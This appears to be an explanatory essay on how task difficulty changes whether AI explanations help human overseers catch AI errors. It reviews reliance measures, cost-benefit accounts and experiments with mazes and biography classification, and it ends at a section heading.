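# How task difficulty for humans changes what AI explanations are worth to overseers

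## What an explanation is supposed to do for an overseer, and what makes a task hard

In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is anything AI systems supply beyond the answer itself to show why that answer is right or wrong. It may be a highlighted sentence, a page of reasoning or an objection from a second AI system. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct the answer, such as a radiologist whose software has flagged a possible bleed in a scan or a programmer reviewing code that a language model wrote. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations improve such decisions, and the results conflict. This may be partly because the tasks range from judgements anyone can make at a glance to problems no person can solve.

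An overseer who sees only an answer can either trust it or redo the whole task. An explanation is meant to let the overseer check the reasons for the answer and accept it only if they hold up.

The European Union has written a version of this hope into Article 14 of its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules according to risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it automatically (automation bias), and disregard, override or reverse it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help, so it does not itself oblige anyone to attach an explanation to each answer. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*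 (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) lists legibility among its ten principles. Under this principle, developers should build interfaces that let reviewers follow an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. Legibility in this sense depends on the reader, since reasoning that a specialist follows easily may mean nothing to the person with the power to approve it. The report also warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many confirmation prompts begin to approve without looking.

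### Kinds of explanation

Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the AI's answer. They were the usual kind of explanation in experiments before language models, and their value varies a great deal from task to task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference text that gives his birthplace. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive, answers "positive", and highlights the passages that swayed it. The reviewer admired the special effects but went on to call the film terrible, so the answer is wrong even though the highlights accurately show what influenced the AI.

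Written reasoning explains in ordinary language how one might reach the answer. A criticism points out faults in an answer or in the overseer's own view. When one experiment, *Beyond Recommender* (2024), cast the AI as a devil's advocate, people accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Opposing arguments make a case for each of two competing answers, as in debate, where two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

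Explanations of all these kinds can be judged on faithfulness and verifiability. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Verifiability is how far it lets the overseer establish whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision only verifiability matters much. A justification the AI made up afterwards can still be a sound proof, while a large model's numerical weights are perfectly faithful but useless to someone making a decision.

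### Relying too much, too little, or well

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, stresses the need for this ability. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will score well but is only complying.

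Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applicants look identical on paper, the AI predicts that both will repay, the lender accepts both predictions, and one applicant defaults. By the usual definition, the lender relied appropriately on the AI in one case and overrelied in the other, though nothing distinguished the two beforehand. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when the overseer follows whichever party is more likely to be right. Their objection is strong for loans, where chance helps decide the outcome. It is weaker for a question about a document or a sum, where the right answer already exists when the overseer decides, although a sensible policy can still produce a wrong answer through bad luck. Counting outcomes is still the practical choice for an experimenter who has the answer key.

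A human and an AI achieve synergy, also called complementary performance, when they do better together than the better of the two does alone. This is much harder than improving on the unaided human, and most teams don't achieve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where the experimenters also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Their earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

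### How to measure what an explanation is worth

Here, an explanation's worth is the overseer's accuracy with the answer and the explanation, minus their accuracy with the answer alone. We subtract the latter because the answer alone often accounts for most of the improvement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people attempting a difficult task got 37.0% right unaided and 49.8% right once they saw the AI's answer. Adding the explanation raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy. If we compared their final score with the unaided one, the explanation would appear to add nearly 13 points, when it was worth roughly nothing. (The same people saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so some may have stuck to a choice they had already made.) Vaccaro and colleagues report larger gains over unaided humans in experiments where the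 AI gave explanations, but that comparison doesn't separate the explanation's effect from the answer's, and those experiments may differ from the others in further ways.

Two other common measures are weaker still. Some experimenters record how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this from appropriate reliance, because the AI's answer may be wrong. Others ask people whether the explanation helped. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessing claims rated written explanations as more helpful than none. They also reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), although an overseer most needs help when the AI is wrong.

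For a task with two possible answers, accuracy depends on only three numbers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the rate at which the overseer accepts its answers when they are right, and b the rate at which the overseer accepts them when they are wrong. The overseer ends up correct by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their account of reliance on this sum of correct acceptances and correct overrides. An invented example shows why one should look at its parts. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. With the answer alone, the overseer accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. With an explanation, the overseer accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Over 1,000 answers that gives:

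| | Answer alone | Answer and explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Wrong answers caught | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 850 | 885 | 900 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 0.85 to 0.885, so by the definition above it is worth 3.5 percentage points. But the overseer now catches 30% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, and would reach an even higher accuracy of 0.90 by accepting everything without reading it.

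Accuracy and error-catching can thus move in opposite directions. The change in accuracy is p times the change in a, minus (1 − p) times the change in b. When p is 0.9, one extra point of acceptance on right answers offsets nine extra points on wrong ones. The better the AI, the more an explanation can raise measured accuracy just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation, each of which raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first kind, people accept only 30% of the answers, all of them right, and catch every error. With the second, they accept 90% of the answers and catch no errors.

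Which outcome an overseer should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the invented example, the explanation prevents 45 wrongful rejections but lets through 10 more errors, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than four and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be the case in a hospital or a power station. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly treat error detection and synergy as separate goals for human oversight, and synergy as the more demanding one. Article 14 is mainly about preventing harm, which puts it closer to error detection.

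Real experiments show similar changes. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications each, with an AI that was right on eight of them. Some participants also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each decision. They overrode 29% of its wrong recommendations, against 38% for people who saw no explanation, while overall accuracy was almost the same (65.5% against 65.9%). This was a small pilot and the differences were not statistically significant, but accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in overrides. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gives firmer support. Explanations based on features made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, while explanations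 that showed comparable examples helped people accept right answers without making them worse at handling wrong ones.

The formula has a limit that matters for hard tasks. Rejecting a wrong answer reveals the right one when there are only two options, but with more options the overseer still has to find it. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people recognise perfectly when it is right, so they rely on it equally well. Yet the person who is 80% accurate alone ends up at 82%, and the person who is 50% accurate alone ends up at 55%. On a problem that nobody can solve, even an overseer who spots every error can't supply the right answer. Catching an error may still be very valuable if the alternative is to act on it.

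### Four kinds of difficulty

"Hard" covers several different conditions, and an explanation has a different job in each.

A task is hard by effort when anyone could find a clear answer with enough work. One example is checking an unsorted list of ten thousand guests for a certain name. A task is hard by ambiguity when several answers look plausible and more work does not settle which is right. Rereading a friend's one-line message, for example, may not settle whether it was sarcastic. A task is hard for lack of knowledge when the overseer lacks expertise that some other people have. Most drivers, for example, need a mechanic to tell them what a grinding noise under the car means. A task is beyond human ability when no person or team could produce the answer unaided in the time available. Nobody could work out by hand tonight how much rain will fall tomorrow on every town in France.

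All four definitions concern doing the task, but an overseer often needs only to check an answer, and checking has its own difficulty. If an AI reports that the guest's name is on line 7,312, the check takes seconds. If it reports that the name is missing, the overseer has to read the whole list. Fok and Weld call tasks like this verifiable on one side only. With the sarcastic message, an AI can point to the exclamation mark, but the overseer has already seen it. People can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one, so a photograph of a worn brake pad helps only a driver who knows what a healthy one looks like. People can also check some answers that no human could produce. Nobody could produce the rain forecast, or follow the calculation behind it tonight, but tomorrow anyone with a bucket can check it for their own town.

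Chance also limits what an explanation can do for an overseer. Whether a borrower will repay depends partly on future events, so no explanation of the present facts can verify a prediction of repayment.

### The three-part claim

According to a common claim, explanations add little on tasks that people find easy, because the overseer can already see whether the answer is right. They help on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the overseer cannot readily find the answer but can judge the reasons given for it. On tasks that no human can do, the claim goes, the overseer cannot check the explanation and must either accept the answer on trust or reject it.

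The expected effect of an explanation on the acceptance rates a (for correct answers) and b (for wrong answers) depends on how hard the task is. On easy tasks, an explanation should barely change either rate. On tasks of middling difficulty, it should lower b without lowering a enough to cancel the gain. On tasks beyond human ability, the overseer cannot tell good explanations from bad ones, so a persuasive explanation should raise both rates.

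The claim is a plausible hypothesis, but there are reasons to doubt it. It assumes that people who could easily check an answer will do so, and experiments conflict even about easy tasks. It is also vague about tasks between easy and impossible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), explanations of maze solutions reduced overreliance on the hard task and had no observable effect on the easy or medium ones, but the explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did not help people who got only 37% right on their own. Both tasks were hard for the people doing them, so difficulty in general cannot explain the difference. The claim also puts every task on a single scale from easy to impossible, and the four kinds of difficulty do not obviously fit on one. The last part of the claim is the easiest to refute, because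 a single kind of explanation that let people reliably reject wrong answers to problems no human could solve would be enough.

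## The view that explanations are worth most on hard tasks

Researchers have often treated overreliance as a nearly fixed habit. In many experiments, people accepted an AI's wrong answers with or without an explanation, and researchers usually attributed this to explanations raising trust or to people anchoring on the first answer they see. One remedy is to force people to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to do this, called cognitive forcing functions, in an experiment with 199 people. A forcing function might make the user wait before the AI's explanation appears. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

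Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt the diagnosis in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and that people overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. So people catch errors without forcing, at least sometimes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh, mostly without noticing, whether catching an error is worth the effort.

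### The cost-benefit account

An overseer who has just received an answer can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking what the AI has supplied. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people take whichever course seems to offer the best return for its cost. They state this only in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Let v be what a right answer is worth to the overseer, p the overseer's estimate of how often the AI is right, q the chance of being right after engaging, and c the effort of engaging, measured in the same units as v. The overseer engages when

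(q − p)·v > c.

An overseer can engage by doing the task or by checking the explanation, so c is the effort required by whichever is easier. An explanation therefore matters only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task and the difference is large enough to change whether the inequality holds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues draw five predictions from their account. As a task gets harder, explanations should reduce overreliance more, because doing the task takes more effort while checking the explanation still takes little. Overreliance should also fall when an explanation is easier to understand, which lowers c, and when a right answer pays more, which raises v. Finally, people should be willing to give up more for an explanation when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to follow.

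The same reasoning explains why so many experiments found no effect. People can tell whether a film review is positive about as quickly as they can read an AI's explanation of its answer. A reading-comprehension question takes more work, but so does following several sentences of argument about the passage. An AI that justifies its estimate of the calories in a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient gives the overseer several guesses to check instead of one. Suppose a passage takes two minutes to read and the explanation also takes two. Then c is two minutes with or without the explanation, and an overseer unwilling to spend two minutes checking will accept the answer unchecked either way. If the passage took an hour to read and the explanation still took two minutes, the explanation could change what the overseer does.

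The account's premise that people treat mental effort as a drawback has good support. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) found that people gave up substantial rewards to avoid demanding memory tasks, and gave up more as the memory load rose. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall, but some of them sometimes chose the harder one, especially when the possible reward was larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow for such differences and claim only that the pattern holds across many people.

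### Five experiments with mazes

To test the predictions, the researchers used mazes, whose difficulty they could vary without changing anything else about the task. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Six online workers tried the mazes first, and the researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed.

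The simulated AI named the right exit for exactly 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot runs, so neither was clearly more trustworthy. The basic explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. In the test they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

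In all, 731 people took part. The second and third experiments reused the first one's data on highlighted paths, so the effect of those paths on overreliance wasn't retested on new people until the fourth experiment.

The main outcome was how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers (the rate b in the accuracy formula). The researchers report differences in log-odds, where the odds are the number of wrong answers accepted for each one rejected. A log-odds difference of 1.74 means the odds are about 5.7 times as high in one condition as in the other. In the table, a positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the condition named first.

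| Experiment | Mazes | Conditions compared | Difference in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Answer alone, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium | Answer alone, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Hard | Answer alone, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium | Written directions, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard | Written directions, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
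| 3 | Hard | Answer alone, path that stops at the wall | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| 4 | Hard | 1 cent, 50 cents per correct maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Hard | Answer alone, highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

**Task difficulty.** The first experiment had 340 participants, half of whom saw highlighted paths. Log-odds are hard to picture, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, a workshop version of this experiment, give a second analysis from which one can work out rough percentages for a typical person on a typical maze. On hard mazes, the highlighted path cut acceptance of wrong answers from about 67% to 27%. On medium mazes the figures are about 20% and 9%, and on easy mazes people accepted well under 1% of wrong answers in either condition. (Someone who picked an exit at random would agree with a wrong answer 25% of the time.)

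The result for hard mazes is clear, and in an exploratory analysis the highlighted paths also made people more accurate on them. The results for easy and medium mazes are weak evidence of no effect. On easy mazes there was almost no overreliance to reduce, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit. The interval for medium mazes runs from a slight increase in overreliance to an eightfold reduction in the odds, so the benefit could be sizeable. The researchers also don't report directly testing whether the effect was larger on hard mazes than on medium ones, and the two intervals overlap.

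Even with a highlighted path, people on a hard maze accepted more wrong answers than people on a medium maze who had no explanation. Difficulty itself pushes people towards accepting. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley found that people exploring data were also more inclined to accept AI suggestions on the harder version of their task, even though the suggestions there were less accurate.

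In the second experiment, another 170 people got the AI's path as a list of moves ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. The list gave the same path as the highlights but took far more effort to check. People who had the list accepted more wrong answers than people who had highlights. In further exploratory comparisons, they did no better or worse than people with the answer alone, at any level of difficulty. This is the best evidence for the account, because the content of the explanation stayed the same and only the effort of using it changed. The results are also evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust, at least for explanations as dry as these.

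In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes on hard mazes easier to see. In one version, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it changed colour there. The 15 people who saw the colour change accepted none of the wrong answers they were shown. There were only about 45 of these in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent, and the experiment was exploratory. Even so, the result suggests that people don't stick with an answer they know is wrong.

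The fourth experiment paid 114 new participants one cent for each correct hard maze in one half of the test and fifty cents in the other. As predicted, they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, but the size of the effect supports the account less well. If checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to nearly 100%, it earns about 0.2 cents a maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. That fiftyfold increase cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of only 2.5, while highlighted paths cut them by a factor of about 12. Money was probably a small part of what a right answer was worth to participants, some of whom said they enjoyed the mazes.

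The fifth experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Each of 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and an explanation for fewer. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find the amount at which the person would value both options equally. The rule printed in the paper would raise the offer from 25 to 37.5 for someone who had just chosen the explanation twice in a row, which is either a misprint or a flaw that would understate high valuations. In the workshop version, people gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes and about 10 on easy ones. In a separate comparison on medium mazes, they gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path and about 7 for written directions.

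Both differences fit the predictions. However, people paid most for highlights on medium mazes, where the first experiment had found no clear drop in overreliance. They seem to have been paying to save effort. That is a real benefit, but an explanation's worth, as defined earlier, is the accuracy it adds.

### How far the mazes reach

Together, the experiments show that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes, and that an easy check on a laborious task can greatly reduce it. How far the results apply to other tasks depends on how closely those tasks resemble mazes.

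The simulated explanations always exposed the error. The path crossed a wall whenever it led to a wrong exit, and only then, so a participant who found a crossing could reject the answer with certainty. Participants could learn this rule during practice, when they found out whether each answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such explanations so that poor quality would not confound the results. They suspect that worse explanations would lead to more overreliance, but they did not test this.

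Real systems make some mistakes for plausible reasons and get some things right for bad ones. Fok and Weld note that even in mazes, a proposed path can normally show that an exit is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because an illegal path does not prove that no legal path exists.

Every maze also had a single answer that anyone could confirm. The large mazes were hard by effort, in the terms used earlier, and the experiments did not directly test tasks that are hard because they are ambiguous, require knowledge people lack, or are beyond human ability. Searching a maze takes more work as the whole grid grows, while checking a solution takes more work only as the path gets longer. A larger maze therefore widens the gap between doing and checking almost automatically. A more obscure medical case does not necessarily widen it, since the obscurity may also make the explanation harder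 to assess.

Vasconcelos and colleagues defend their use of mazes partly for practical reasons. Mazes need no expertise, and a guess among four exits seldom matches the AI's answer, whereas a guess on a yes-or-no question would match half the time. The researchers also compare mazes with chess and Go, where people do use AI. The suggested exit corresponds to a suggested move, and the highlighted path corresponds to the future play the AI shows to justify that move.

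This comparison holds for some positions. If the AI claims a forced checkmate in two moves and shows how it answers every reply, a patient amateur can confirm it. But a player usually wants to know which move is best, and one promising line of play doesn't show that the other moves are worse. Fok and Weld describe a maze with the same problem, where the overseer must say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. They expect that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would not help the human and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, since the overseer would still have to find the other two paths. They expect that showing the shortest path to all three exits would help. They have not run the experiment, but their reasoning seems right to me for chess, because judging most suggested moves is more like the shortest-path question than the original maze.

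The maze results carry over best to problems whose solutions are slow to find and quick to check, such as fitting a school's classes into a timetable without clashes. Fok and Weld call the maze case "unusual" among the tasks researchers have studied. They judge that explanations let people check the answer in only five of the 29 earlier tests they list, including the maze work. Vasconcelos similarly says in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that developers have few techniques whose explanations take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." Microsoft's design guidance *Verification-focused explanations* uses a maze as a model case, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual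 users.

### Can the account be wrong?

A more general worry is that the account can explain almost any result if researchers estimate the effort involved only after seeing the results. Before the maze experiments, the same team preregistered two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The team saw no sign of the effects they expected and stopped both experiments early. They concluded that five paragraphs were not hard enough, because people could skim for key words. In the hard condition without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one experiment and at least 17 of 57 in the other described doing this. That is reasonable evidence, but it came after the experiments had failed. The team had expected five paragraphs to take a lot of effort,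 and a designer trying to predict whether an explanation will help could easily make the same mistake.

The treatment of cognitive forcing raises the same concern. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest in one place that forcing works by making the task harder, and in another that it works by making reliance on the AI take more effort. The second suggestion fits the account well, but the first fits badly, because their first experiment found that people given only an answer relied on it more when the maze was harder. To settle such questions, experimenters would have to measure how much effort it takes to do the task and to check the AI's answer before they look at reliance, for instance by timing people on each. The fifth maze experiment comes closest, because it measures how much people value the help separately from how often they accept wrong answers.

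The maze experiments also limited the influence of trust as far as possible. The interface gave the AI no name or personality, and in pilot runs even small changes, such as adding a progress bar or stating the AI's accuracy, affected the results. Outside the laboratory, a fluent explanation may raise p, the overseer's estimate of how often the AI is right. This shrinks the left side of the inequality and makes checking seem less worthwhile, even if checking also takes less effort with the explanation.

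*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, separates cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that only make it seem more authoritative or complete. It relies on a large preregistered experiment from 2025 in which explanations from language models, on their own, made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Citations of sources, and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations, were associated with less overreliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF document. Compared with people who had only the document, those who also had explanations written by a language model relied on the AI more, and those who also had retrieved passages relied on it less. When the answer was a list or summary that drew on several parts of the document, the written explanations increased reliance, and accuracy was slightly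 lower with either aid than with the document alone. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted the easy answer because checking was hard. This fits the cost-benefit account, but if explanations were worth most on hard tasks, we would expect them to help most with these more complex answers.

One experiment contradicts this view more directly. Andreas Butz and colleagues at LMU Munich found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but that the effect vanished as decisions became harder, perhaps because the explanations also became harder to check.

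## The view that explanations help only where people already know the answer

The Munich researchers interpreted their result using Fok and Weld's theory from a year earlier that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The Munich group added a stronger claim that when a case is ambiguous, people can verify the answer only if they already have a good idea of what it should be.

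### The argument from verification

Suppose an overseer cannot verify the AI's answers and does not know when the AI tends to fail. Always following the AI gives the AI's accuracy, always ignoring it gives the overseer's own, and switching at random gives something in between. To do better than both, the overseer has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and an explanation can help with that only if it gives evidence about whether the answer is right.

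Research on human groups suggests the same. Psychologists call an answer demonstrable if someone who has it can show the others that it is right. A group can solve a mathematical problem with a demonstrable answer if just one member has the solution and the others know enough to recognise it. On matters of judgement, such as whether a building is beautiful, nobody can show that an answer is right, so the group can only try to agree.

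Fok and Weld argue that most explanations do not let an overseer verify the AI's answer. Highlights that match the overseer's hunch reinforce it, and when highlights conflict with it, the overseer often finds it easier to explain the conflict away. Highlights can expose a clear error, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they seldom do. An overseer who spots bad reasons also still has to solve the problem from scratch.

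Fok and Weld support this premise with their list of 29 earlier tests. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and stated confidence worked as well without the explanation. The premise fits all 29 results, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

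Most of those tests used explanations that showed how much each feature of the input had counted towards the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the fluent reasoning of newer language models, measuring how well it lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything gets only 0.5. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. Adding outside information helped, for instance by fact-checking the reasoning, but rewording it didn't. The readers in these comparisons were other language models standing in for people, so the scores are limited evidence about human overseers.

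Written explanations sometimes help people a little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable drop in people's willingness to override wrong advice. The effect barely reached statistical significance. It is consistent with the claim that explanations *rarely* help much, but not that they never help.

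Fok and Weld's last premise is that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Some, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, depend partly on chance. Others, such as deciding who deserves a loan, may have no demonstrable answer. But verification is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still save enough effort to be useful. Their examples come mainly from tasks that researchers had chosen to study, such as spotting fake reviews, and they don't estimate how common verifiable tasks are in ordinary work.

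### Judging the outcome or the strategy

As described earlier, Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. They call this usual standard outcome-graded reliance and prefer another, strategy-graded reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, they have acted sensibly, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. The outcome standard counts those rare cases as overreliance.

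An overseer's best strategy depends on what they know. An overseer who knows only the two track records should always follow the party with the better one, which can never produce synergy. If they also know where the AI tends to fail, they can do better by overriding it in those cases, as experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's answer can also help them decide whether to trust it, if the AI is seldom wrong when it answers yes but often wrong when it answers no. Fok and Weld claim that an explanation rarely improves on these strategies unless it lets the overseer verify the answer.

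The distinction matters most on hard tasks. The less an overseer knows, the more reasonable it is to follow a fairly accurate AI without checking its answers. An experimenter who looks only at the AI's mistakes will record this as overreliance, and will find more of it as the task gets harder, even if the overseers are behaving sensibly.

### The biography experiment

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked people to read short biographies from the web and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They wanted to study ambiguity, a kind of difficulty that the maze experiments had left out. The biographies all take about the same work, but the hard ones fit more than one profession.

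The AI was a simple classifier based on which words a text contains, and it was right on 89% of biographies not used to train it. The researchers produced the explanations with LIME, a common method for estimating which parts of an input affected a model's answer. LIME makes many copies of the text with different words missing, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. Participants who got explanations saw highlights on the words that counted most for and most against the AI's answer.

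Of the 200 participants left after exclusions, 97 saw highlights and 103 saw only the AI's answer. The researchers selected 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Each person judged nine of these alone, then the other five with the AI's help, mixed in with 14 biographies on which the AI was right. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were correct.

The unaided answers also supplied the measure of difficulty:

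d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most common answer, and 0.2 is that share if answers were spread evenly over the five professions. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. One biography describes a man who guides mathematics teaching for the Shanghai education authorities. Its score of 0.475 means about 62% of people gave the same answer, since 1 − (0.62 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.475. The easiest biography, which scored 0.055, describes a woman who began her teaching career at an elementary school. The AI classed her as a professor. Because the score measures disagreement, not error, a biography that misled everyone in the same way would count as easy.

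People agreed with the AI's mistakes much more often as difficulty rose. Highlights lowered this agreement on easy biographies, and the benefit shrank as difficulty increased until it vanished. The interaction, meaning the change in the effect of highlights with difficulty, was statistically significant (p = .039, where p is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance alone). The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy (below 0.25), medium and hard (above 0.5). From their published models one can work out rough percentages for a typical participant:

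| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong answer, easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer, medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer, hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| Gave the right answer, easy | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Gave the right answer, medium | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Gave the right answer, hard | 34% | 18% | 20% |

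The AI's wrong answers misled people even on biographies that nearly everyone got right alone, and on those, highlights undid roughly half of the damage. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, because people could answer for themselves, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. The researchers suggest that people who are sure of the answer can check the AI against it, which people torn between two professions cannot do.

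### How strong the biography result is

The interaction is significant for agreement with wrong answers but not for accuracy (p = .118). Separate tests on easy, medium and hard biographies found no reliable difference, for agreement or accuracy, in how far the AI pulled people away from their unaided answers with and without highlights. Even on easy biographies the p-values were about .14, so the recovery from 78% to 86% may be partly luck.

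There were also only three biographies in the easy group and three in the hard one. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between individual texts, so p = .039 probably overstates how likely the pattern is to hold for new biographies. The hard biographies were not extremely hard, either. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues give the highest difficulty as 0.66, although their list of items stops at 0.611. At 0.66, 47% of people still agree on an answer, far more than the 20% expected from guessing. The hint in the data that highlights might do harm on even harder cases is therefore an extrapolation.

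A further problem is that, on the hard biographies, about half of the participants gave the AI's wrong answer on their own, before seeing it, and only about a third gave the right one. The researchers had tried to avoid this by keeping only biographies on which the most common answer among 12 volunteers differed from the AI's, but the later participants evidently read the texts differently. Much of the agreement with the AI on hard biographies was therefore a shared mistake, and highlights of the words behind that mistake will naturally look convincing.

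Finally, the researchers analysed only the biographies on which the AI was wrong. Highlights might also have changed how often people accepted its right answers, so we can't tell from this experiment what the highlights were worth overall. The experiment also covered just one task and one type of explanation, as Zhang, Buchner and colleagues stress. Raees and Papangelis note that experiments measuring appropriate reliance often leave out task difficulty, so there are few comparable results.

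### Brain activity and noisy images

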